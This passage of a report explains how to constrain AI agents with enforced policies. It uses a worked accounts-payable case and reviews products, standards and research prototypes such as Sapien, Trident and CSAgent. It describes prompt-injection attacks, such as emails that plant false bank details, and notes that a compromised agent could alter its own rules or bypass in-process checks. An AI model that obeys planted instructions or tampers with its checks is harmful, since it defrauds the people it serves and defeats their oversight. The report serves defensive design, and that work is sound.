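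A 91% success rate would be excellent for a coding style preference but poor for a rule about payments. Dhuri recommends using the file to state what the organisation wants and enforcing limits in software. That advice is sound, but the case for it rests mostly on how the two mechanisms work, because the experiment could not compare them properly. Enforcement can also be incomplete. Dhuri also cites a system called ContextCov, which turned written rules into automatic checks and reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% for the same rules in the prompt. Dhuri's own gate stopped every attempt because somebody could list the forbidden requests in advance.

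Enforced rules can also cover more than forbidden addresses. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a test with customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, which had hundreds of lines of rules on cancellations, refunds and payments. The shop's rules depended on the state of each order. The researchers translated the rules into a logic program that checked the agents' actions. When agents broke the rules, enforcement improved compliance without preventing them from completing their tasks. Average running time changed by less than 7% and cost by less than 4%, so speed is a weak reason to rely on instructions alone.

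### What four products control

NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs agents such as OpenClaw inside a sandbox, is an example of enforced settings. NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes a baseline file that lets the agent reach only five groups of internet addresses. The rules also specify which program may connect and whether it may only fetch data or also send it. When the agent tries an unlisted address, a separate program called OpenShell blocks the connection, logs it and asks the operator whether to allow it. If the operator approves, the agent can use that address for the rest of the session.

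The buyer then chooses a tier, which adds ready-made presets to the baseline. Restricted adds none of its own. Balanced, the default, adds sites where developers download software, and web search if the buyer has chosen a provider. Open adds messaging and office services.

Suppose the accounts-payable company uses Outlook for email. Open is the only tier that includes Outlook, so a hurried administrator might choose it and also give the agent access to Slack, Telegram and WhatsApp. Supplier data could leak through any of them. The company would do better to start from Restricted and add the Outlook preset by hand. It should also test the file restrictions on its own machines, because NVIDIA promises only "best-effort" enforcement of them.

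Network rules cannot distinguish a genuine change of bank details from a fraudulent one. NemoClaw could block all such changes if the ledger handled them at a separate web address, but if the ledger uses one address for everything, the company needs a tool that examines individual calls.

Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit as open-source software in April. Its policy engine checks each tool call before it runs, so a company could write a rule that requires a clerk's approval for calls involving bank details. The company should also confirm which of the toolkit's three modes (strict, permissive or audit) is switched on, because an audit mode normally records violations without stopping them.

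The toolkit's checks run in the same process as the agent, according to a May blog post (Microsoft, 2026), and this is its main weakness. *AgentKernel* (2026) argues that a compromised agent could therefore alter the rules, skip the check or call a tool directly. That paper proposes a rival design, but its criticism follows from Microsoft's own description. The risk is greatest for an agent that can run arbitrary code. The accounts-payable agent has no shell, so it has fewer ways to tamper with its checks.

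According to the third-party guide *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, the project recommends running agents in separate containers (closed-off environments for programs) for stronger isolation. The guide lists the toolkit as a public preview in 2026. The consultancy Rubinlake, in its assessment *Agent Governance Toolkit*, advises buyers to assume that security testers' findings apply to their own installation until they have checked their version. Rubinlake also expects most teams to struggle more with deciding who owns the policy files than with the enforcement software.

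Microsoft's governance templates are a separate product. An administrator attaches one when approving an agent. Most of a template's contents concern identity, monitoring and access to documents, including audit logs, alerts about unusual activity and restrictions on sharing SharePoint content with outsiders. Microsoft states in its documentation for a May 2026 preview that Agent 365, the service that manages these agents, "doesn't enforce runtime behavior". Other Microsoft services do some of this enforcement. For example, the default template includes a Defender feature for blocking suspicious activity while an agent runs. The default template does not require a clerk to approve a change of bank details in a ledger.

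An administrator can also apply a template without putting all of it into effect. Microsoft's guide *Agent templates* explains that some policies need further configuration, which for the SharePoint policies means opening another administration page. An administrator can assign an identity policy to an agent that doesn't sign in through Microsoft's identity service, but the policy may do nothing. Customers cannot edit the built-in policies, though they can add certain identity policies of their own. A changed template applies only to newly activated agents, and agents that are already approved keep the old one.

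Google Cloud's posture template is the easiest to adopt and the least relevant to the accounts-payable agent. *Predefined posture template for secure AI, essentials* says customers can deploy the template without changes. Five of the template's policies restrict notebooks, the online workspaces in which developers write and run code, for instance by disabling file downloads and administrator access. Six detectors report data, models and jobs that don't use encryption keys managed by the customer. These sensible precautions can suit many customers unchanged because notebooks and encryption keys work in much the same way everywhere.

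None of the eleven settings limits what an agent may do with its tools. A buyer could easily assume otherwise, because the template covers a Google product called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Even if the company deployed all eleven and showed an auditor which NIST controls they support, its agent could still change any supplier's bank details.

### Guidance from CIS and NIST

The Center for Internet Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (April 2026) applies the CIS Controls to the part of a system where an agent plans and calls tools. The Center warns that organisations cannot apply the Controls directly to agents and have to interpret them. The guide helps them do this, but they must still translate its advice into rules for the product they use.

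CIS (2026) wrote the guide with two security companies, Astrix and Cequence, and released it alongside guides on language models and on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Both companies sell security for the kinds of systems the guides cover. Their experience is useful, but a buyer should ask whether a recommendation requires a specialist product or can be met with existing software.

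In July, CIS (2026) added a workbook, an interactive spreadsheet in which teams assign safeguards to systems and owners and track their progress. It covers the inventory and oversight of AI systems, the security of software and suppliers, and data protection. The workbook is useful for finding agents that nobody is responsible for. But it records only what people enter, so a team can mark a safeguard as complete without changing the agent's permissions.

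NIST's overlays are further from use. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the NIST project's name since October 2026, still lists both agent overlays as proposals, and only a concept paper from August 2025 supports them. A vendor that claims to follow NIST's agent overlay today can only be following a proposal.

| Offer | Scope | Who enforces it | Threats named | Room for change | Published test results |
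|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft governance templates | Identity, monitoring and document access | Microsoft's identity, data and security services | Microsoft names tool misuse, misconfigured agents, prompt injection and data leaks | Built-in policies fixed; some identity policies can be added | None in the documentation |
| Google Cloud posture | Developer notebooks and encryption keys | Google Cloud, which blocks some settings and reports others | None | Ready to deploy unchanged | None in the documentation |
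| NVIDIA NemoClaw | Network connections and files | OpenShell, outside the agent | Connections to unlisted addresses | Tiers, presets and custom rules | None in the policy documentation |
| Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit | Individual tool calls and messages between agents | A library in the agent's own process | Microsoft claims to cover ten agent risks listed by the security non-profit OWASP | Customers can edit the rules and the code | Speed; outside security findings |
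| CIS guide and workbook | CIS Controls as they apply to agents | The organisation | Unauthorised actions, data leaks and unintended changes | The organisation interprets the advice | None announced |
| NIST overlays | Single agents and groups of agents | The organisation | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Not yet known | No agent overlay to test |

The market is weakest in the last column. Microsoft found that a full check by the toolkit takes about a tenth of a millisecond, and the project includes a benchmark of 30 attack scenarios. But none of these suppliers has shown that organisations using its profile lose less money or data than organisations without it, so buyers have to choose a profile by its design and then run their own tests.

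### Templates named after laws and standards

Several products offer templates called "hipaa", "soc2" or "pci-dss". HIPAA is the US law on the privacy and security of health information. SOC 2 is a type of auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, and PCI DSS is the payment-card industry's security standard. The templates are very short, though their names suggest that loading one makes an agent comply with the law or standard. *Policy Templates*, the documentation of a software library for governing agents, lists eight rules for "hipaa", seven each for "soc2" and "eu-ai-act", and six for "pci-dss".

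Other profiles are even shorter. An example in *Policy Templates*, from the documentation for LiteLLM, software that passes requests to AI models, lists three content filters and describes them as a policy that "enforces HIPAA regulations". The security vendor Akto is more careful. In its *Guardrail Presets*, it tells users that the HIPAA preset fills in a form and that nothing takes effect until they review and save it.

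Rules like these can meet some technical duties and contribute to others. HIPAA shows where they stop being useful.

| Duty under HIPAA | What a technical rule can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to health records | Block records outside the agent's job | Decide which records the job requires |
| Keep and review activity logs | Record every tool call | Read the logs and follow up |
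| Protect data in transit | Require encryption | Check every connection the agent uses |
| Assess risks to health information | Very little | Carry out the assessment and act on it |
| Train staff | Nothing | Provide the training |
| Agree contracts with suppliers who handle the data | Block suppliers without a contract | Negotiate and sign the contracts |
| Notify patients after a breach | Help identify whose data leaked | Investigate and send the notices |

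Even the technical column depends on the quality of the rule. Many filters look for patterns, such as the format of a US social security number. A pattern filter would probably miss "the headteacher's wife starts chemotherapy on Tuesday", though anyone in a small town could identify the patient from it. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026), a self-assessment of the Agent Governance Toolkit, states that the toolkit detects personal and health data only through patterns. The toolkit also has no system for managing consent and no automated process for handling people's requests to see their own data, although it includes a template for GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which contains duties on both.

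A SOC 2 coverage figure depends on what is being counted. The same self-assessment reports that the toolkit addresses "4/5 criteria" for SOC 2. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* groups 61 criteria under security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so Microsoft's five appear to be these broad categories. An auditor also examines how a company works, including its hiring, supervision and response to incidents, and rules about tool calls cannot supply these practices.

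These templates still have a proper use. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that compliance staff should choose from templates and fill in the values, because this takes judgement about risk but no programming. A hospital's privacy officer, for example, may know exactly which records an agent needs but not how to program. A template called "health data filters" would serve that officer just as well as one called "hipaa" and would be less likely to be misunderstood.

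Loading several templates together can cause a different problem. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a system in which each policy gives an agent's next step a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a violation. The system combines the scores as

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the separate scores and v is the total. Suppose the system stops any step whose total exceeds 0.5, and a hospital loads one template for health data and another for card payments. If each gives a routine billing step a score of 0.3, either template alone would let it through. Together they produce 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, and the system stops the step. Staff who see this happen all day will want to switch something off, so the hospital should test the combination before using it.

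### Reading "full" and "partial" coverage

Vendors often publish a table that rates their product against each part of a standard. Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance* does this for the Agent Governance Toolkit. It states that it is a self-assessment and no substitute for a qualified auditor. According to its summary, the toolkit fully addresses 28 of 42 relevant safeguards (67%) and partly addresses another ten.

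The table beneath the summary doesn't match those figures. Of its 54 safeguards, 35 are rated "full" and 13 "partial", while four are listed as gaps and two as not applicable. The summary also says Microsoft assessed all 18 CIS Controls, but the table has no entries for Controls 9 (email and browsers), 12 (network infrastructure), 15 (service providers) and 18 (penetration testing). An attacker would reach the accounts-payable agent by email, so for this company the omission of Control 9 matters more than the percentage.

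The 35 "full" ratings amount to 65% of the safeguards in the table but only 23% of the 153 in the CIS Controls. Many of the safeguards missing from the table have little to do with agents, so 23% would be an unfair score. But Microsoft chose which ones to count as relevant, so a buyer should look at what it left out.

The evidence behind a rating matters even more. Microsoft awards "full" for the safeguard on reviewing incidents after they happen because the toolkit's documentation includes a template for one. A company that has the template but has never held a review doesn't meet the safeguard. For managing data, the evidence is a document describing how to record where data came from. Other ratings refer to working software that a buyer can test, such as a list of permitted tool servers.

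Microsoft uses a stricter definition of "fully addressed" in its self-assessment against NIST's AI risk framework, requiring production-ready code with tests and documentation. But it gives that rating to the category on aligning policies with legal requirements, and the evidence it lists is a set of mapping documents like the self-assessment itself. A vendor that follows this method can improve its score by writing more mappings.

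A buyer can often learn more from the "partial" entries, because Microsoft explains what is missing. In the CIS mapping, for example, Microsoft notes that the toolkit stores logs and lets people search them but doesn't review them automatically. A company that reads this entry knows it has to assign somebody to review the logs.

### Questions for a buyer

A buyer can save time by asking about the agent's job before comparing features. If the answer to either of the first two questions is unsatisfactory, the buyer can usually rule the product out as the main safeguard.

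1. **Which action would do us the most harm, and does the profile cover it?** For the accounts-payable company, the answer is changing a supplier's bank details, followed by sending a payment. Google Cloud's posture covers neither.
2. **What stops that action if the model attempts it anyway?** The vendor should be able to name the software that refuses the call. If the only answer is an instruction file, the company needs another control.
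3. **Can the agent get around the check?** The buyer should find out whether the check runs in the agent's own process and whether the agent holds passwords that let it reach the ledger by another route.
4. **Which parts work as soon as we load the profile?** The vendor should list every setting that needs further configuration, a particular licence or a particular way of signing in. It should also say whether the profile blocks violations or only records them.
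5. **Can we change the rules, and will the change reach agents already in use?** A stock profile will rarely fit the job exactly, as the next section explains. With Microsoft's templates, an edit affects new activations only.
6. **Who has attacked it, in which version, and what got through?** Results for speed don't answer this, and neither does a list of risks that the vendor claims to cover. If no results exist, the buyer should budget for its own tests.
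7. **What do the compliance claims count?** The buyer should choose three "full" ratings that matter to its agent and ask to see each one working. A document or blank form means the company still has that work to do.
8. **Who here will own the profile?** Somebody has to approve changes, answer the clerk whose work it blocks and notice when the vendor releases a new version. If nobody has time for that, a smaller profile with fewer rules will probably serve the company better.

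## Fitting a profile to one agent's job

Tailoring can remove most of the misfit between a stock profile and an agent with one narrow job. It helps less when an agent handles varied requests, because the same payment can be correct in one task and theft in another. Researchers have built prototypes that write or select rules for each task. These block most attacks in tests, but the agent runs slower or completes less work. The products researchers surveyed in spring 2026 still relied on rules fixed in advance.

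### The tailoring steps

NIST's guidance for the federal baselines lists the usual tailoring activities, and an organisation can add others. In plain words, the process runs as follows:

1. Choose the baseline that matches the harm a failure could do.
2. Identify the controls that the organisation already runs centrally for all its systems.
3. Drop or narrow the controls that don't apply to this system.
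4. Where a control applies but won't work, choose a compensating control.
5. Fill in the values that the baseline leaves open.
6. Add controls for risks that the baseline doesn't cover.
7. Write down how staff should put each control into effect.

The organisation records its reasons throughout. It can consider cost and schedule, but NIST expects it to justify each decision by risk and business need.

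NIST also publishes the assumptions behind its baselines, which helps an agency find the gaps. It assumes general-purpose, networked systems with several users. It doesn't assume there is a dishonest employee or a skilled attacker already inside, so an organisation that faces either will probably need extra controls. A stock agent profile also rests on assumptions, but its author may not have written them down. The ten settings in the accounts-payable example would suit an agent that gets most of its email from colleagues, but this agent gets its email from outside the company.

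### The ten settings before and after

The company has already chosen its profile, so it starts with the controls it runs centrally. It has a log server for all its systems and sends the agent's log there, where the agent can't alter it.

Next, the company looks for settings that don't fit the job. The agent needs no web pages and sends no email, so the company denies both. It keeps the rule against shell commands, even though this agent has no shell tool, because a software update might add one.

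The company wants a clerk to approve every change to a supplier's bank details, but suppose its ledger uses the same tool call for every kind of edit. The harness then can't require approval for bank details alone, and a prompt for every edit would interrupt the clerk all day. The company instead uses a compensating control inside the ledger, giving the agent a login whose changes to bank details wait until a clerk confirms them.

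The company then sets the values. A normal batch of invoices takes about 40 tool calls, so it keeps the limit of 50. It also caps any payment the agent requests at €10,000. Finally, it requires clerks to phone the supplier before confirming new bank details, using a number that was on file before the request arrived.

| Setting | Stock value | Tailored value | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox read | Allow | Allow for the invoices mailbox only | Other mailboxes hold staff and legal matters |
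| Invoice folder read | Allow | Allow | Every task needs it |
| Ledger write | Allow | Allow, but the ledger holds new suppliers and bank details for a clerk | A false record would redirect later payments |
| Payments | Ask | Ask up to €10,000, to accounts on file only; deny the rest | Clerks make larger payments themselves |
| Outgoing email | Ask | Deny | The job involves no sending |
| Web access | Allow | Deny | The job involves no web pages |
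| Shell | Deny | Deny | An update might add a shell tool |
| Stored passwords | Deny | Deny | The harness logs in to the ledger for the agent |
| Logging | On | On, with a copy on the central log server | The agent can't alter the copy |
| Action limit | 50 | 50 | A normal batch takes about 40 calls |

The last column lets reviewers challenge the profile. They can't say much about a limit of 50 on its own, but they can check whether a batch really takes 40 calls.

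Under the tailored profile, a fake notice about a new bank account changes nothing by itself. The ledger puts the change on hold, and the clerk phones the supplier, who has never heard of the new account. Clerks also have to phone about every genuine change, and the company loses the protection if they stop calling. The company also has to test whether the new settings work, which a later section covers.

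### Why some misfits survive

Suppose that on Monday a manager asks the agent to enter the week's invoices in the ledger, and on Friday asks it to pay the ones that are due. A payment request is part of Friday's task, but on Monday it means the agent has made a mistake or is following planted instructions. The tailored profile applies the same rules to the request on both days, because those rules don't take the task into account.

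Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe the same problem in a personal assistant that can send money. One user asks it to refund whoever sent them money last week, and another asks for a summary of their inbox. A fixed rule that permits transfers could let an attacker steal money during the summary, but one that forbids them would prevent the refund.

The stock profile uses a permission prompt for payments because a prompt avoids that choice. But the clerk sees the same prompt on Monday and Friday, and has to remember what the agent is supposed to be doing.

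The problem grows as the agent's work becomes more varied. Tiffany and colleagues accept that fixed rules suit an agent with a single purpose. The accounts-payable company can therefore expect to gain more from tailoring its profile than a company whose assistant both books travel and pays bills.

Fixed rules are hardest to write when the details of a legitimate payment arrive during the task. *Trident* (2026) gives an example. A manager has forwarded a caterer's email about a team event, with an invoice and a few requests. The user asks the agent to take care of it and pay from the team account. The caterer's name appears only in the email, and an attacker has added a line giving new bank details.

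A rule that allows payment to any account would let the agent send the money to the attacker. A rule that allows only suppliers on file would block that account but still let the agent pay a supplier who had nothing to do with the event, or pay the caterer twice. A rule that names the caterer would fit, but nobody can write it before opening the email.

### Writing rules for one task

A contextual policy is a set of rules that software generates or narrows for the agent's current task. A static policy, such as the tailored profile above, is complete before the task arrives. Sapien, a prototype developed largely at Google and published in October 2026, shows how a contextual policy can work. Suppose a user types "Pay my Acme invoice".

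Before the agent starts, a separate model turns the request into rules. Its only inputs are the request and the documentation for the tools, so an attacker who controls emails or web pages cannot influence the rules at this stage. Under the rules for the Acme request, the agent must read the list of invoices before paying, the payee must be Acme, and the amount must match an invoice on the list.

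Ordinary software then checks each tool call against the rules. If the agent tries to pay before reading the list, or to pay someone else, the software blocks the call and reports which condition failed. The agent can try again, but it can't change the rules.

The rules become narrower as the agent gathers facts. The model wrote them before anyone knew the payment amount, so it used a condition instead. Once the agent has read the list, the software stores the result and checks the proposed payment against it. If Acme's invoice is for €430, the agent can pay only €430.

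Some requests give the model almost no detail from which to write rules. If the user says "Do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien at first permits the agent only to fetch the list. The model then writes further rules from the list's contents. The user has in effect made the list part of the request, so anyone who can edit the list can shape the rules.

The caterer's email raises the same difficulty. Sapien can require a payment to match the email, but that gives no protection if an attacker wrote the bank details in it. The rule has to use an account number from a safer source.

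### Filling in a payee from a trusted record

Trident, a design from November 2026, does this by splitting the agent's work among three models. A planning model chooses the actions but never reads text from outside. A reading model reads the caterer's email but can't call any tools. A policy model writes the rules and sees only the user's instructions, the tool descriptions and the policy documents. Ordinary software checks everything the models produce.

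Before deployment, an administrator writes a fixed policy that no task can exceed. In the caterer example, the policy allows payments of up to $5,000 to three suppliers on file. The policy also contains a library of templates, which are rules with a blank to fill in. The payment template permits one payment of at most $5,000 to a particular account, provided the account number comes from a supplier's record. The policy model can select this template and tighten it, for instance by lowering the cap to a sum the user mentioned, but it can't write new templates or loosen existing ones.

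When the task begins, the agent can read the email and reply to Jane, but can't pay anyone. To identify which of the three suppliers sent the invoice, the planning model queries the reading model, which has to choose from a fixed list of answers. The agent looks up that supplier, and the software copies the account number from the supplier's record into the template. The agent can now make one payment to that account. The attacker's account number can't fill the blank in the template, because it comes from the email.

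The email could still point the agent to the wrong supplier, and an attacker could use it to inflate the bill up to the cap, since there is no trusted record of the amount. If the caterer also charges a small damage fee, that second payment exceeds the limit for the task, so the software prompts the user about it.

Trident's rules would also help against the earlier bank-details fraud on the accounts-payable company. They treat anything an agent wrote in an earlier task as untrusted, so an account number the agent had changed the week before couldn't fill the blank.

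The design also measures how far outside text can steer the agent. Choosing among *n* possible answers costs log₂ *n* bits, so naming one of three suppliers costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The administrator sets a budget β for such answers and a budget σ for signals such as whether a call succeeded. If the trusted inputs, the models' random choices and the user's decisions stay the same, an attacker can produce at most

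2^(β+σ)

different sequences of visible actions. *Trident* includes a proof of this, which the proof-checking software Lean has verified.

With both budgets at zero, planted text can't change the sequence, but at realistic settings the limit is loose. A typical run on the harder of the two benchmarks used roughly 24 bits or more, and a 24-bit budget permits almost 17 million sequences. The fixed policy still applies to all of them and is the more useful protection. The budgets never stopped anything in the main tests.

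### Preparing rules by predicted intent

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, September 2025) describes a system called CSAgent. Before any user makes a request, a model predicts the purposes a user might have for each action and writes a separate set of rules for each purpose. If the purpose is to clear out temporary files, for example, the agent may delete a file only if it is old enough and in a temporary folder. If the purpose is to remove one particular file, the user must have named it. Developers can read and correct these rules before release.

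When a request arrives, a model picks the matching purposes from the prepared list. Software then checks each action against the rules for that purpose. A developer could prepare a purpose called "pay an emailed invoice" and require the account number to match the supplier's record. If nobody predicted the purpose of a request, CSAgent asks the user or tells the agent to find another plan.

CSAgent's policy is static by this report's definitions, although the task determines which part applies. The model can choose the wrong set of rules while the agent is working, but it can't write a new set.

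### How the three systems performed

All three systems stopped most attacks. Their percentages can't rank them, because the researchers counted attacks in different ways.

| System | Source of the rules | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien | A model writes them for each task | AgentDojo: 5–7%; Toolathlon: 35% | AgentDojo: 1 to 5 fewer out of 97 than the unprotected agent; Toolathlon: within 4% of it |
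| Trident | A model writes them within a fixed policy and selects from its templates | ReplanInject: none with a careful reviewer, 3–5% if the user approves everything | ReplanInject: 54–74% under attack |
| CSAgent | A model drafts them before release and developers can correct them | AgentDojo: 2.0%; AndroidWorld: 1.2%; AgentBench: 0.1% | AgentDojo: 35% under attack, against 54% for the unprotected agent |

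Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien under the harshest assumption, that an attacker had complete control of the agent. They checked whether the rules allowed any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal, so the model's own resistance to planted instructions did not affect the result. They used 949 attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of short tasks such as banking and email, and 212 on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks across 32 applications.

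They also tried a simpler contextual policy, a list of permitted tools for each task. It stopped 83% to 87% of the attacks on AgentDojo but only 32% on Toolathlon, where Sapien stopped 65%. The Toolathlon result matters more for payment fraud because the attacks there misuse tools that the task needs. Tiffany and colleagues wrote those attacks themselves, so attacks written by another team might give a different figure.

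More than four-fifths of the attacks that beat Sapien depended on meaning, which exact rules can't judge. In one test case, the attacker's goal was to make a summary of interview feedback describe a rejected job candidate as a "strong hire". A rule can specify which file the agent may write, but it can't easily check whether the summary is honest.

Trident's main test was ReplanInject, a new benchmark of 45 tasks. In almost all of them, part of the plan depends on an email or other outside text. Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are like this, so a system can score well on AgentDojo by settling its plan before it reads any of that text. CaMeL, an earlier design that works this way, blocked every attack on ReplanInject but completed only 7% of the tasks with GPT-4.1, even when there was no attack.

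With the same model, Trident completed 54% of the tasks under attack, compared with 20% for an unprotected agent. It did much worse on the 18 tasks where the outside text decided which actions to take, as the caterer's email does. Under attack, it completed 22% to 41% of these, depending on the model. The tests used older models because the newest ones resist the standard attacks, so the results don't show how much Trident would add to a current model.

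The result of no successful attacks also depends on the user rejecting every request that shows the attacker's action, which a hurried clerk wouldn't manage. When the researchers approved every request, up to 4.8% of the ordinary attacks succeeded, and the strongest attack designed against Trident succeeded 10% of the time.

Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent defends against 99.36% of attacks. This figure uses the geometric mean of the three attack success rates in the table; an ordinary average would give 98.9%. On AgentBench and AndroidWorld, they paired users' requests with mismatched actions and counted how often the rules rejected the action. They didn't plant any instructions in these tests. This is a reasonable way to test the rules, but it doesn't show what a determined attacker could do.

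CSAgent's protection reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed under attack by about a third. Gong and colleagues treated all email and web content as untrusted and ended a task at the first refused action. In ordinary use, a person could have approved some of those actions.

Writing new rules also takes time. An average Toolathlon task took about 11 minutes with Sapien and 9 without it, which many users would accept. The short AgentDojo tasks took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 without it. An accounts department with hundreds of similar invoices would notice the delay. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing rules for similar tasks, which would bring Sapien closer to a library of ready-made profiles.

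### Objections to contextual policies

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that text capable of hijacking an agent may also hijack a model that judges the agent's actions. Sapien and Trident reduce this risk by keeping outside text away from the model that writes the rules, with exceptions such as the to-do list.

Results for another system, Progent, suggest that this separation matters. Progent's model can revise the rules after reading what the tools return, so text planted there could lead it to permit an attack. Trident tested Progent with every revision approved, and between 7% and 42% of attacks on ReplanInject succeeded.

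Separation doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. In one Sapien test, the model wrote a rule for "London Luxury Hotel", but the database entry was "London Luxury", so the rule didn't match. Other rules were too loose, which accounted for 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon. Trident handles such mistakes better, because a badly written task rule still can't take the agent beyond the fixed policy.

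Auditors, by contrast, complain that they can't review rules that don't exist yet. Gong and colleagues had a model write a policy for the same function several times, with its randomness set to the minimum. The versions had an average similarity of only 0.76, where 1 would mean identical. An auditor who reviews a sample of past rules therefore has only weak evidence about future ones. The score doesn't measure how often the differences would let a harmful action through.

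Trident gives the auditor a fixed policy and a list of templates to review. The accounts-payable company could use its tailored table as the fixed policy and allow each task's rules only to narrow it. An auditor would then know that no task allows web access or a payment above €10,000, whatever the model writes.

The hand-written policy made little difference to Trident's results, however. With GPT-4.1, Trident completed 54.2% of attacked tasks using the hand-written policy and 52.5% using a generic policy built from the list of tools. If the user approved everything, 4.1% of attacks succeeded with the hand-written policy and 5.8% with the generic one. The main benefit of the fixed policy is that it refuses some calls outright, so a careless user cannot approve them.

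CSAgent's rules are also available for review, but the applications in AndroidWorld had about 150 policies each. Few auditors would read all of those closely, so an organisation that chooses CSAgent for its transparency should check that somebody has read them.

Vague requests are harder to deal with. If a user writes "handle my inbox", Sapien's model has little basis for excluding anything. If the user says "reply to Bob" and the inbox has messages from two Bobs, the rules allow a reply to either. Trident has the same trouble with requests such as "do what this email says". When the user approved everything, 14% to 28% of attacks on such tasks succeeded, depending on the model.

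Software could ask the user to clarify before it writes the rules. Tiffany and colleagues propose this for Sapien but haven't built it. A company can do something simpler now by giving managers standard requests to choose from, such as "pay the approved invoices due this week". That would suit routine accounts work but remove much of the appeal of a general assistant.

Fixed rules may also work better than their critics suggest. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, attached security labels to agents, tools and databases, and wrote rules for how information could pass between them. Such a rule could stop text in an outside email from determining where a payment goes, whatever the task. They report that no attack in their benchmarks succeeded and that the agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one.

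But they measured attacks and usefulness on different benchmarks, so the results don't show how many legitimate tasks the rules would have blocked in the settings where they stopped the attacks. With the caterer's invoice, for example, a label can show that the account number came from outside, but somebody still has to supply the correct one or approve the payment.

### What products offer now

Wang and colleagues found no contextual policies in the products they examined in their May 2026 survey. They studied 21 agent systems and found 14 policy layers, meaning separate ways for someone to give an agent rules. These came from 11 products, with three in Claude Code and two in Cursor. Eleven of the layers were static, and three took their rules at the start of each session. None generated or rewrote its rules during a task.

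Wang and colleagues argue that products rely on fixed rules, approvals and access limits because companies have learned from experience that people state their intentions more reliably than models can infer them. The argument has some force. When a person writes "only read files in this folder", the software doesn't have to infer which files it may read.

But the survey shows only what companies sell, and they may have other reasons for selling it. Static rules are cheap and fast, and customers already understand them. Most of the research on alternatives is recent, and both Sapien and Trident appeared after the survey. Wang and colleagues also relied on public documents, so they could have missed protections that companies don't describe.

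Wang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why no product automatically checks an agent's actions against the user's original request, but they say nobody has tested either. Customers may see no value in a safeguard they never notice, or they may lose patience when an agent refuses a request without an obvious reason. Without evidence about companies' decisions, the absence of contextual policies from products is only weak evidence that they don't work.

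A company that has only static rules can still get part of the benefit by dividing the job between two agents. An invoice agent could read the mailbox and write ledger entries, but be blocked from making payments. A payment agent could then pay approved entries without access to the mailbox. Instructions planted in a supplier's email would reach an agent that can't send money. Some invoice text, such as supplier names and payment references, would still reach the payment agent through the ledger, so the company should limit what those fields can contain and keep the clerk's approval for each payment.

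## Setting defaults that people will keep

People tend to keep a default that takes little effort, but they work around one that interrupts them all day. A profile that requires approval for every action can therefore leave an agent with fewer limits than a milder profile. The best-documented case is Claude Code, where many users responded to frequent permission prompts by approving almost everything or turning the prompts off. A company does better to prompt people only about the few decisions they can check, and to have software allow or block the rest.

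### Why defaults matter

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of how defaults affect choices, with 73,675 participants. On average, a default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If two options are otherwise equally popular, this means that about 63% of people end up with an option when it is the default, compared with about 37% when the other one is. This is close to the 27% advantage that Columbia Business School quotes for the preselected option. But results varied widely. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two of them people chose the default less often.

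The average may also be too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this across a large collection of studies on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented. It found no remaining evidence that nudges work on average, but its main result pools defaults with quite different techniques. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates the effect of defaults separately at 0.58 standard deviations, based on only 14 results, with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. Defaults probably do change behaviour, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

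In 2021, Google began turning on two-step verification for users who hadn't asked for it. By February 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million people, and it reported a 50% fall in compromised accounts among them. Google published no comparison group with that figure, so part of the fall may have had other causes. Two-step verification also rarely interrupts people once it is on, because most log in on a new device only now and then. An agent that asks permission for each action can interrupt the same person dozens of times a day.

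### How a strict default led to loose practice

For a long time, Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced an alternative in March 2026, describes the old default as "purposefully conservative".

Many users gave their agents broad permissions. Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97% of permission prompts. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had a rule allowing shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives, including one that deletes or uploads files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Anthropic recommends that mode only inside isolated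 containers and virtual machines, but its figures don't show how many of those sessions were isolated.

A careful developer can easily end up with approval rules that are too broad. Suppose the developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent asks permission to run the tests, then asks again after each change, and every prompt breaks the developer's concentration. The prompt offers to approve similar commands from then on, so the developer accepts. A broad rule stops more prompts than a narrow one, so the rules get broader. Weeks later the agent writes a script that deletes the wrong folder, and an old rule lets it run. An auditor who checked only the product's default settings would still find that the agent asks permission for everything.

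The 97% doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. If only one request in a hundred deserves a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, but people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which has little to do with vigilance.

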